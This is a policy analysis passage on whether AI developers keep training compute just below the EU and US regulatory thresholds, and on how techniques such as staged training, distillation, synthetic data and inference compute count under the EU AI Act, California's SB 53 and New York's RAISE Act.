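Nvidia got within 2% of a cutoff with two different products, which is a very clear example of bunching. An AI lab has similar control over its training compute. It could also make up for a smaller training run by improving something the threshold doesn't count, as Nvidia did with memory. Better training data is an obvious option, because the compute formula includes the number of training tokens but not how useful they are.

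AI labs have a much weaker incentive to stay below a threshold than Nvidia did, though. Nvidia stood to lose a market worth several billion dollars a quarter, whereas The Future Society estimated that complying with the EU's rules at 10^25 FLOP would cost about €1 million per model. Nvidia was willing to cut the H100's processing power almost sevenfold to keep selling in China. In the earlier worked example, even a $20 million compliance cost held back only labs that wanted to use less than twice the cutoff amount of compute.

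Staying under the threshold was also cheap for Nvidia, but it may not be for an AI lab. Nvidia switched off parts of an existing chip design for one country and kept selling the full version everywhere else. A lab that sold a bigger model elsewhere would have to pay for a second training run to make a smaller one for Europe, or keep the bigger model out of Europe.

The biggest difference is that outsiders can measure a chip's performance but can't measure a finished model's training compute by inspecting it. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, and anyone who buys a chip can test it, so the H20's 1.3% margin is easy to calculate. Because one company made nearly all of the chips in question, it is also easy to compare each product with the one it replaced. A model's parameter count may be visible, but the number of training tokens isn't, and the developer often publishes neither. Outside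 estimates are too rough to distinguish a model that stopped 1.3% short of 10^25 FLOP from one that used twice as much.

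## Do AI models cluster below the compute cutoffs?

Nvidia's switched-off cores were evidence of how it got below a cutoff. A lab that stops a training run early leaves no such evidence in the finished model, so outsiders have to look for signs of undertraining in data on many models. The best public data come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,600 models. Its counts show no obvious cluster below 10^25 FLOP, but they probably wouldn't show one even if a fair number of labs were limiting training to stay under the cutoff.

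### The counts

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed were at or above 10^25 FLOP, and could give a compute figure for 25 of them. Its table *Compute-intensive models*, which has entries up to March 2025, also covers models below that threshold.

| Estimated training compute | Table, March 2025 | List, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 15 | Not listed |
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 8 | 9 |
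| 2 to 5 × 10^25 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 1 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 1 | 2 |

The top two rows each cover one doubling of compute, and their counts of 15 and 8 are weak evidence of bunching. At least three of the 15 are fine-tuned versions of other models in the same row, which leaves at most 12. If 20 models each had an even chance of landing on either side of the line, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would happen about half the time.

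The models also aren't concentrated just below the cutoff, as they would be with bunching. Only one, xAI's Grok-1.5, has an estimate between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and that figure is just a midpoint between the estimates for the models before and after it. Seven are between 7 and 8 × 10^24, and five of those have 70 to 73 billion parameters and 15 to 18 trillion training tokens. A model of that size should fit on a single server with eight chips, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has to be split across two. Developers probably choose about 70 billion parameters more because of server capacity than because of EU law. Meta released its 70-billion-parameter model on the same day as the 405-billion one, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company can't have been trying to keep the whole family out of the upper tier.

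Just above the line, where bunching should leave a gap, the mid-2025 list has six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25.

Almost all of these models are too old to test the rule, though, and some are older than the Act. For models already on the market when the EU's duties began in August 2025, the European Commission gives providers until August 2027 to comply. The counts are more useful as a rough picture of the distribution before the rule had much effect, which a later study could compare with newer models.

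There is even less data at 10^26. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold, at about 4.6 × 10^26. The only other such model on the mid-2025 list is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run in September 2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

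Models may also cluster near a threshold because the regulator set it where models already were. The Commission based its 10^23 FLOP threshold on eight models with around one billion parameters, whose compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Models of that kind would be common near 10^23 FLOP whether or not anyone was avoiding the rule.

### Estimates that cross the line

Epoch AI rates only nine of its 25 figures as high-precision. For many of the others, the developer has published too little to calculate compute from parameters and tokens or from chip time, so the researchers estimate it from the model's test scores. For each test, they fit a curve relating scores to compute, using models whose compute is known, and find how much compute would normally produce the model's score. The estimate is the median across all the tests.

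When tested on held-out models with known compute, the method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of those models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, used 6.3 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The method estimated 2.0 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put both above the 10^25 threshold.

Test scores are an especially poor guide to undertraining because they measure capability. If a lab stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and made up the difference with better data, its model would score like one trained above the cutoff, and the method would place it above the cutoff too.

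Compute estimates can differ even for better-documented models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the usual formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta also published the model's training chip time, which gives 9.98 × 10^24 FLOP assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. That is only 0.2% below the 10^25 cutoff. *Compute-intensive models* uses a midpoint of 7.9 × 10^24.

Sometimes a judgement call decides which side of a cutoff a model is on. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 had used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25. But Inflection had reported about 10^25 for its previous model, and Inflection-2.5 was better, so the researchers assumed the newer model had used at least as much and entered it at 10^25.

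GPT-4.5 shows the same problem at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its test scores suggest that its training used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI later estimated the cost of the run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips working for 90 to 165 days. At 30 to 50% of peak speed, those chips would perform between about 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of that range is above the threshold.

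Two more features of the data would bias a bunching test. First, the mid-2025 search was designed to find models above 10^25, so it probably missed more models below the line than above it, which would hide bunching below the line. The researchers also listed 22 models that they thought were below the line but might be above it. Second, their totals leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts if the data aren't public. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI. If private synthetic data added the same proportion to a model listed at 8.5 × 10^24, its total under the EU's count would be about 1.06 × 10^25.

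### How many extra models would be needed

A bunching test requires an estimate of how many models there would be at each size without the rule, which Epoch AI's lists don't include. If a researcher estimated that there would be 30 models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the actual number would typically differ by chance by about 5.5, the square root of 30. Researchers usually take an excess seriously only if it is at least twice that, so they would need to find about 41 models, 11 more than expected.

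At that density of models, labs in the earlier worked example with a value of scale of $50 million would move about nine models to just below the cutoff if compliance cost $2 million, and about 27 if it cost $20 million. So with perfect data, the researcher would miss the effect of the $2 million rule but easily see the effect of the $20 million rule.

Errors in compute estimates can hide bunching. Suppose 11 labs that would have trained models with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP stop at 9.5 × 10^24 instead, and that outside estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. Only about four of the 11 models would then appear in the range from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25. Nearly half would appear above 10^25, and the rest would appear below the range. If the labs had not held back, about three of the 11 would still have appeared in that range by mistake, so the bunching would raise the visible count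 by less than one model.

It is also uncertain how many models would fall below the cutoff if labs weren't avoiding it. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If more models appear below 10^25 one year, labs may be avoiding the cutoff, or smaller developers may have reached the compute that leaders used two years earlier.

To test whether the threshold causes the clustering, a researcher could check whether models also cluster at 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25, where no duty begins, or whether models sold in Europe cluster more than those that aren't. The most convincing evidence would be a cluster that moved when the Commission used its power to change the threshold, as the clustering of Japanese cars did when the weight steps moved. Even then, a researcher would need the developers' own figures, because the errors in outside estimates are larger than the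 gap being measured.

### What developers tell the regulator

The Commission collects those figures mainly for models above the threshold. Under its guidelines, a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is below that, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to notify anyone. The notifications would therefore show how many models are just above 10^25 but not how many are just below.

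The European Commission also lets providers estimate compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 is consistent with a true value from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. An estimate's whole range falls below the 10^25 threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24.

The margin allows for honest uncertainty, especially before training has finished, but doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions and notify the Commission if they learn that the model has crossed the threshold. Still, a lab with a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 could estimate 9.5 × 10^24 by choosing a slightly low figure for how busy its chips were, and it would be hard to show that this was deliberate. This would be a reporting response, like a French employer declaring 49 workers. A cluster in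 the reported figures could come from such underreporting, from labs that actually trained smaller models, or from both.

Labs that deliberately stay below the threshold may not stop right at it, either. The EU also counts compute used after pre-training, so a lab that plans to improve its model later needs to leave some room. DeepSeek, for example, used about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, which is 13 to 19% of the estimates for V3's training compute. A lab that planned to add the same share and stay below 10^25 FLOP would have to stop pre-training at about 8.4 to 8.8 × 10^24. Because each lab would leave a different amount of room, the cluster would be wider and have a lower peak than the one formed by Nvidia's chips.

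### Other reasons to fall short

DeepSeek-V3 is a well-known example of a strong model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate based on chip time gives 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Either figure is less than half the threshold, so avoiding the EU's upper tier is a poor explanation for the model's size. A lab that only wanted to stay below the line could have used at least twice as much compute. DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia made for China, and used them for about 57 days. At that rate, reaching 10^25 would have taken nearly six months. A shortage of chips and an efficient design are enough to explain the model's size.

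A developer's budget can put a model close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold by accident. The French company Mistral reportedly spent a little under €20 million on training Mistral Large, which would have bought about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the rental prices of early 2024. With €17 million, it would have reached about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and in the data it would have looked like a company avoiding the rule. Developers also have to divide their money between the final run and experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the final run took the smaller share at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as Epoch had earlier found at OpenAI.

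Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model that went on the EU market in July 2026, is a better candidate for avoidance. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists 17 trillion tokens of text for its models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. Training the larger model on that text would take about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and images and audio would add an unknown amount. The model came out after the EU's duties had begun, and compliance costs could matter more to its developer, which probably has less to gain from scale than a company competing for customers.

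But there are ordinary explanations for Apertus too. It has 70 billion parameters, the same popular size as before, and would have needed nearly 24 trillion training tokens to cross the cutoff. The institute used only permissively licensed datasets and removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, so it may not have had that much good text.

The institute's summary, one of the few kinds of document that the Act makes developers publish, doesn't mention the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The form has no field for training compute, and a provider can describe the amount of text by ticking a box for more than 10 trillion tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that box covers any training compute above 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

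The same question arises for GPT-5 at the 10^26 FLOP cutoff. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used far more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift in spending from pre-training to post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

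Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. As a rough illustration, a lab that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. It may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, though it isn't clear how much that mattered.

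Regulation plays no part in this account, and the dates make a regulatory motive unlikely. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. President Trump had rescinded the federal rule at 10^26 in January 2025, and California's law didn't take effect until January 2026. At 6.6 × 10^25, the model was also far above the EU threshold, so its size didn't exempt OpenAI from the EU's duties. Even if OpenAI was preparing for future American laws, it had little reason to stop a third below 10^26.

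Even the biggest companies have a limited number of chips for training, because they also need them for experiments and for serving users. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that labs need to be sure of their methods before they commit to a long and expensive pre-training run. Grok 4 suggests why, since xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model but reviewers didn't find it clearly better than smaller rivals.

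Under these explanations, models would fall short of the cutoff by widely varying amounts, whereas avoidance would put them just below it, with some room left for later training. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 fit these explanations better than avoidance, while Apertus could fit either. Evidence of the developers' intentions might settle such cases, but there is little of it. Yew and colleagues could point to few documented cases of avoision under the Act in 2025. A lab that is avoiding the rule has good reason to keep quiet, because admitting that it trimmed a model to escape the upper tier would invite the Commission to place the model there anyway.

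### What undertraining costs in capability

A developer can train a model slightly below a compute cutoff with almost no loss in performance. Suppose a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.05, a typical value for language models. A model trained with 90% as much compute has an error about 0.5% higher. With half the compute the error is 3.5% higher, and with a tenth it is 12% higher. At the recent growth rate of frontier training compute, a 10% cut is equivalent to about three and a half weeks of growth.

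Users would be unlikely to notice the difference between a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 10^25. A lab that planned to train just above the threshold would therefore find it easy to choose to stay below it, if it cares about compliance costs at all. This weakens the argument that undertraining at least makes models safer. A lab that cuts its run from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^25 does give up some capability, but one that cuts from 1.1 × 10^25 avoids the duties with practically the same model.

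How a lab divides its compute can matter much more than a small change in the total. In a joint article, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compare GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The extra training for o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. That training and more time to think before answering raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%. They argue that spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have changed performance.

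A lab that planned 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training could cut it to 9 × 10^24 and add 7 × 10^23 of reasoning training, for a total of 9.7 × 10^24, and still get a better model than it first planned.

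## Can splitting a run or building on other models keep compute out of the count?

A lab that moves compute from pre-training to reasoning training still has to count both. Other ways of improving a model may leave some compute out of the total, because the lab used it in an earlier run, on a different model, or after training ended. Whether this keeps the model below a threshold depends on which compute the law requires the lab to count.

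Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four such techniques under President Biden's executive order, the EU AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047. They estimated how much compute each technique could save and proposed a remedy:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model heavily | About 15% more compute gives a detectable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
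| Reusing a model as a teacher | Up to 10 times less training compute | Cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or make the threshold 10 times lower for students |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20 to 76% less training compute | Halve the threshold for enlarged models, or cut it to a fifth |
| Using more compute to answer each question | About 100 times less training compute, or 1,000 to 10,000 times less for maths and coding | Convert the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training and add it |

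Labs use all four techniques to save money or build better products, so using them isn't evidence of avoidance. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings.

### Training in stages

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and later trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. Together the two runs exceed the American cutoff of 10^26, but neither does alone. Biden's order didn't mention fine-tuning, so it was unclear whether the developer had to add the two runs together. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26, so it would have missed this model. The AI Act sets its threshold for the "cumulative" compute used in training, and one of its recitals (explanatory passages before the articles) includes fine-tuning in that total.

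Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting all fine-tuning goes too far. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. To separate this everyday work from retraining disguised as fine-tuning, they looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model.

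They started from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022, which measured how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as compute grows. The loss varies by about 1% for random reasons, so it has to fall by about 2% before a researcher can be 95% sure that the model has improved. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15, the extra compute needed is

0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

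They rounded this up to 15%. Fine-tuning would count toward the threshold if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several. They estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $100 million, so fine-tuning a model of that size would count only if it cost more than $15 million, and the rule would affect only large organisations. The drawback is that a developer could use a true total of just under 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP without being counted as crossing the threshold.

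The 15% figure depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, used in the earlier estimates of the penalty for undertraining, a 2% improvement takes about 50% more compute. The Chinchilla formula also includes a minimum loss, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the exponent of 0.15 applies only to the loss above that minimum. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the loss above the minimum is about an eighth of the total, so lowering the total by 2% would take roughly three times the compute. On this calculation, 15% is far too strict.

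But fine-tuning can improve a model much more than the same amount of extra pre-training, which makes 15% look too lenient. Pistillo and Villalobos show test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, and in all three the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance using only 0.1 to 1% of the training compute.

Reasoning training has made this problem bigger. Under the 15% rule, the extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably wouldn't have counted. Estimates of the extra training for DeepSeek's R1 range from 13 to 19%, so whether it counted would depend on which estimate the regulator accepted. An exemption for small amounts of fine-tuning made sense when fine-tuning mostly adjusted a model's tone, but it would now leave out some of the most productive training labs do.

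### One provider, one model

The European Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, treat staged training more simply. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, the draft would have allowed a provider's own modifications to create a new model. Under the final version, everything a provider does to a model after starting its large pre-training run counts as part of the same model, including fine-tuning after release and work done by others on the provider's behalf. A separate test, based on one third of the model's original compute, applies only to other firms that modify it.

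A provider that trains the same parameters in five stages of 3 × 10^24 FLOP has one model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. It can't restart the count by renaming the model or waiting a year between stages. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that the provider's duties run from the start of pre-training through every later phase, including changes after the model is on the market.

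A provider could contest this by citing the recital, which describes cumulative compute as covering activities that improve a model "prior to deployment". On a narrow reading, training after release wouldn't count. The Commission's broader reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model that gains new abilities after release is no safer than one that had them from the start.

The total also doesn't depend on where a provider does the computation. Research in 2026 found that splitting a run across separate hardware raises its cost but is still possible.

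### Students and enlarged models

Distillation is harder to account for, because the student model can have entirely new parameters while much of its ability comes from another model. Pistillo and Villalobos group it with two methods for agents, which are programs that learn by acting, for example in a game. In "kickstarting", trained agents guide a new one, which can then surpass them. In one experiment, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. "Reincarnation", which also builds on earlier agents, took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the previous agent, but only two to five times less to beat it.

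The evidence for a tenfold saving is weaker for language models. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller. These figures describe size, and a smaller student may also be less capable. Orca, a student of OpenAI's models, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but that comparison doesn't hold performance constant either. The MiniLLM experiment did hold performance constant, and its best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

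Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the EU threshold for student models to 10^24 FLOP, to match a tenfold saving in compute, but MiniLLM's result would justify lowering it only to 4 × 10^24. They argue that 10^24 would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above that level by the end of 2024. But they point out that a team of six developed Orca, so many more developers could adopt the technique.

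Their other proposal is to cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. This avoids estimating how much compute distillation saved, but it also covers very weak models. A university that trained a tiny model on a frontier model's answers would have the same duties as the frontier lab.

A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and then train the enlarged model, which learns faster because part of it already works. Starting from a model half the size saved 45% of the compute for one version of BERT and 22% for a version of GPT-2. The method with the highest estimate saved 76% on an image model called DeiT-B, 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT. Most of these models have a few hundred million parameters or fewer, while models near 10^25 FLOP usually have tens of billions, so the savings may be quite different for the larger models.

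If one provider trains a small model and then enlarges it, the EU counts the compute from both stages but doesn't adjust for the efficiency gained. Pistillo and Villalobos would account for it by lowering the EU threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP or even 2 × 10^24. This seems hard to justify when the law doesn't adjust for better data or a better design, which also let developers do more with less compute. Setting lower thresholds for specific techniques would also give developers a reason to switch to techniques that don't have a lower threshold.

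In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) expect any definition of cumulative compute to encourage designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose, so they prefer a general principle to a long list of rules. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and their recommendations don't bind the Commission.

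### What the EU adds up

Erben and colleagues propose counting computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to that model in its current state. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11. A count limited to parameter updates would have left out the self-play, which made up more than 99% of the compute.

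The Commission requires providers to count all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, including the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Orrick reports that the Commission left out only the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would have left out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, because it resembles any other dataset. But they conceded that the Act's recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

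| Compute spent on | In the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and the same provider's later training of the model | Yes |
| Training parameters that the provider merges into the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, apparently including samples that the provider discards |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Training a separate teacher model | Probably not, but lawyers read the rule differently |
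| Answering users' questions | No |

Suppose a provider uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model and another 2 × 10^24 to run a teacher model that produces private training data. The student's total is 8 × 10^24, below the upper tier's threshold of 10^25. If the teacher's training doesn't count, that total is the same whether training the teacher took 10^24 FLOP or 10^26. The student still isn't safely below the threshold, because the Commission lets estimates be off by 30%, and a total 30% higher would be 1.04 × 10^25.

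If the same data were public, the total would be only 6 × 10^24. The exclusion makes sense for a developer that downloads a dataset, since it may not know how much compute went into it. But as Orrick describes it, the exclusion depends on whether the data are accessible, not on who made them. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 that had spent 2 × 10^24 on its own synthetic data might therefore argue that it could drop to 9 × 10^24 by publishing them. It would also be giving the data to its competitors, which is a lot to give up to avoid a compliance cost of around €1 million.

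Discarded samples can make up much of the total compute, because labs often generate many answers and train only on the best. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. If a lab generates eight answers of equal length and keeps one, it uses 16 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training. The total is 22 if every answer counts, but only eight if the discarded ones are left out. Erben and colleagues considered this a reason not to count synthetic data at all, because the same training example can take vastly different amounts of compute depending on how selective the lab is. Counting every sample at least gives the lab less room to argue about which ones contributed.

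Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 2 × 10^24 each, and then merges them. Adding the full compute of both versions counts the base model twice and gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which gives 8 × 10^24. This seems right, because that is how many operations the provider performed.

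They are more lenient when a developer combines several trained models in a mixture of experts. For ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would record 10^25, the compute of the largest part, instead of the total of 10^26. They reason that combining models mostly reuses abilities the parts already have. They admit that this could hide compute if a developer combined one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators switch to counting the total if developers exploit it. At a threshold, starting with the total would be safer, since the developer has already paid for all that training and presumably expects to benefit from it.

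Erben and colleagues also suggest that developers needn't track minor operations in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. This would save a lot of pointless record-keeping. Training the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Near a cutoff, however, 20% is a big allowance. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could appear to have used 9.7 × 10^24 if its developer left out 19%. Regulators could still ask for the missing amount, but they would first need a reason to suspect it mattered.

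### The teacher's training

The rule that a provider's later work counts toward the same model is hard to reconcile with leaving out the training of a teacher. A lab might have a model trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trains that model further with 4 × 10^24, the total reaches 1.2 × 10^25 and the model enters the upper tier. If it instead trains a new student with 4 × 10^24 and uses 10^24 to run the first model as the teacher, the student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. But if distillation saves 60% of the compute, as in MiniLLM, the student performs like a model trained without distillation on 10^25.

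DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines in a way that would remove much of this difference. According to the law firm, anyone who distills or quantises (stores the same parameters with fewer bits) a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP has to take the original model's compute into account.

It makes sense to count the original compute for a quantised model, which is a compressed copy, and for a student that starts from some of the teacher's parameters. But a student that starts from scratch and sees only the teacher's answers has no parameters that the teacher's training updated, so the rule about direct contributions to parameter updates seems to leave that training out. For a teacher whose parameters stay fixed, Erben and colleagues likewise recommended counting the compute used to run it but not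 the compute used to train it. DLA Piper also makes its point while discussing the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, where the consequence is mostly paperwork. At 10^25, the same interpretation would determine whether a small student has to undergo the same evaluations as the largest models.

There are good practical reasons to leave a teacher model's compute out of its student's total. One teacher can train a hundred students, and adding its full compute to each would count the same operations a hundred times. A student's developer also may not know how much compute the teacher used. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, used 17 models, many of them closed, with secret compute figures. Erben and colleagues argue that even with full information, nobody knows how to translate a teacher's compute into a share of the student's ability.

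These reasons are much weaker when the same company owns both models. The company knows how much compute it used to train the teacher, and it chose to put the results into the student. One could argue that distilling its own model is a way of continuing to develop it, and that the guidelines would therefore treat the two as one model. One could also argue that a student with its own pre-training run and parameters is a new model in any ordinary sense, and often a much weaker one. The Act's upper tier is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, so how much ability the student gains should matter more than who owned the teacher.

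Pistillo and Villalobos describe the most troubling version, in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model below the threshold. If the law covered only models that customers can buy, the developer would escape the extra duties for both.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market without selling it, by using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company could therefore have duties for a teacher model that also runs in the background of a commercial service. The Commission would then learn that the teacher exists and how much compute it took, but the student's compute total would stay the same.

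It is less clear whether making training data for a student is such a process. The provider could argue that the student is the product and that customers never depend on the teacher. It could also cite the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission could reply that the teacher is essential because the student couldn't exist in its current form without it. If neither argument fully succeeds, the outcome may depend on what else the company does with the teacher. The Commission can also avoid the dispute by designating a sufficiently capable student, even if the student is below 10^25.

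Labs distill mainly because a small model is much cheaper to run for millions of users. No lab would train a huge teacher model just to avoid compliance costs, because the training would cost many times as much as complying. When a distilled model falls below the threshold, that is usually a side effect, but the model's abilities are the same whatever the lab's motive.

### California and New York

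California's SB 53 closed the gap for staged training by counting compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original run. A developer that trained one model twice, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP each time, would exceed the threshold with a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data generation, so its count may be narrower than Europe's. If a developer trained a student with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and spent 2 × 10^25 generating private data, the European method would give 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that only the 9 × 10^25 counted. But SB 53 handles a hidden teacher better because it also covers internal models. A developer has duties for a teacher above 10^26 even if it never releases the model.

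The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. This clause was close to Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, with a minimum cost that would have exempted a small model distilled at a university. It would also have added a notch at $5 million. The final version follows California's law, which has no such clause.

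These details probably don't affect whether many models cross either state's 10^26 threshold yet, since few models are near it. They matter more in Europe. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that AI development now relies heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reasoning training and reward models, which score another model's answers. All of these can use a lot of compute, and laws often don't count it.

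### Thinking longer instead of training longer

A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing the model, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. General performance usually levels off beyond that, but maths and coding keep improving. In those areas, 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

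The evidence comes from experiments where a model makes many attempts at a problem. On a maths test, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. On a coding test, 1,000 times more compute per problem helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains are probably smaller in other kinds of work. A computer can check whether a program runs correctly, so one good attempt in a thousand is enough, but picking the best of a thousand business plans is much harder.

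None of the laws that Pistillo and Villalobos examined counts the compute a model uses to answer. They propose converting any use above a normal baseline into the equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations to answer, and a developer raises that to 10^15. They treat this as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, bringing the total to 10^26 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

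The example shows how hard the rule would be to apply. Going from 10^11 to 10^15 is a 10,000-fold increase, but the example treats it as 1,000-fold. The baseline is also ambiguous, because it is described as compute per request, but 10^11 operations is roughly what a model of that size needs for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use 1,000 times the baseline, so a regulator that applied the figure to whole requests would put almost any model of that size over the threshold.

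Even with a better baseline, the total would depend on how people used the model. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers briefly and above it when a customer pays for an hour of reasoning. The developer can't know the total before training, so a compute threshold would lose one of its main advantages. If anyone can download the model, the developer also can't control how it is used after release. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute used to answer users is outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, though they think a combined measure could be useful in other settings.

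For a popular product, avoiding a rule this way would also use more compute overall. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and makes up the difference by using 1,000 times more compute per answer. A 1,000-token answer would take about 10^17 operations instead of 10^14. After a billion answers, the extra compute used for answering would equal the compute saved on training. A company with many users would reach that point quickly, so it would do better to train the larger model.

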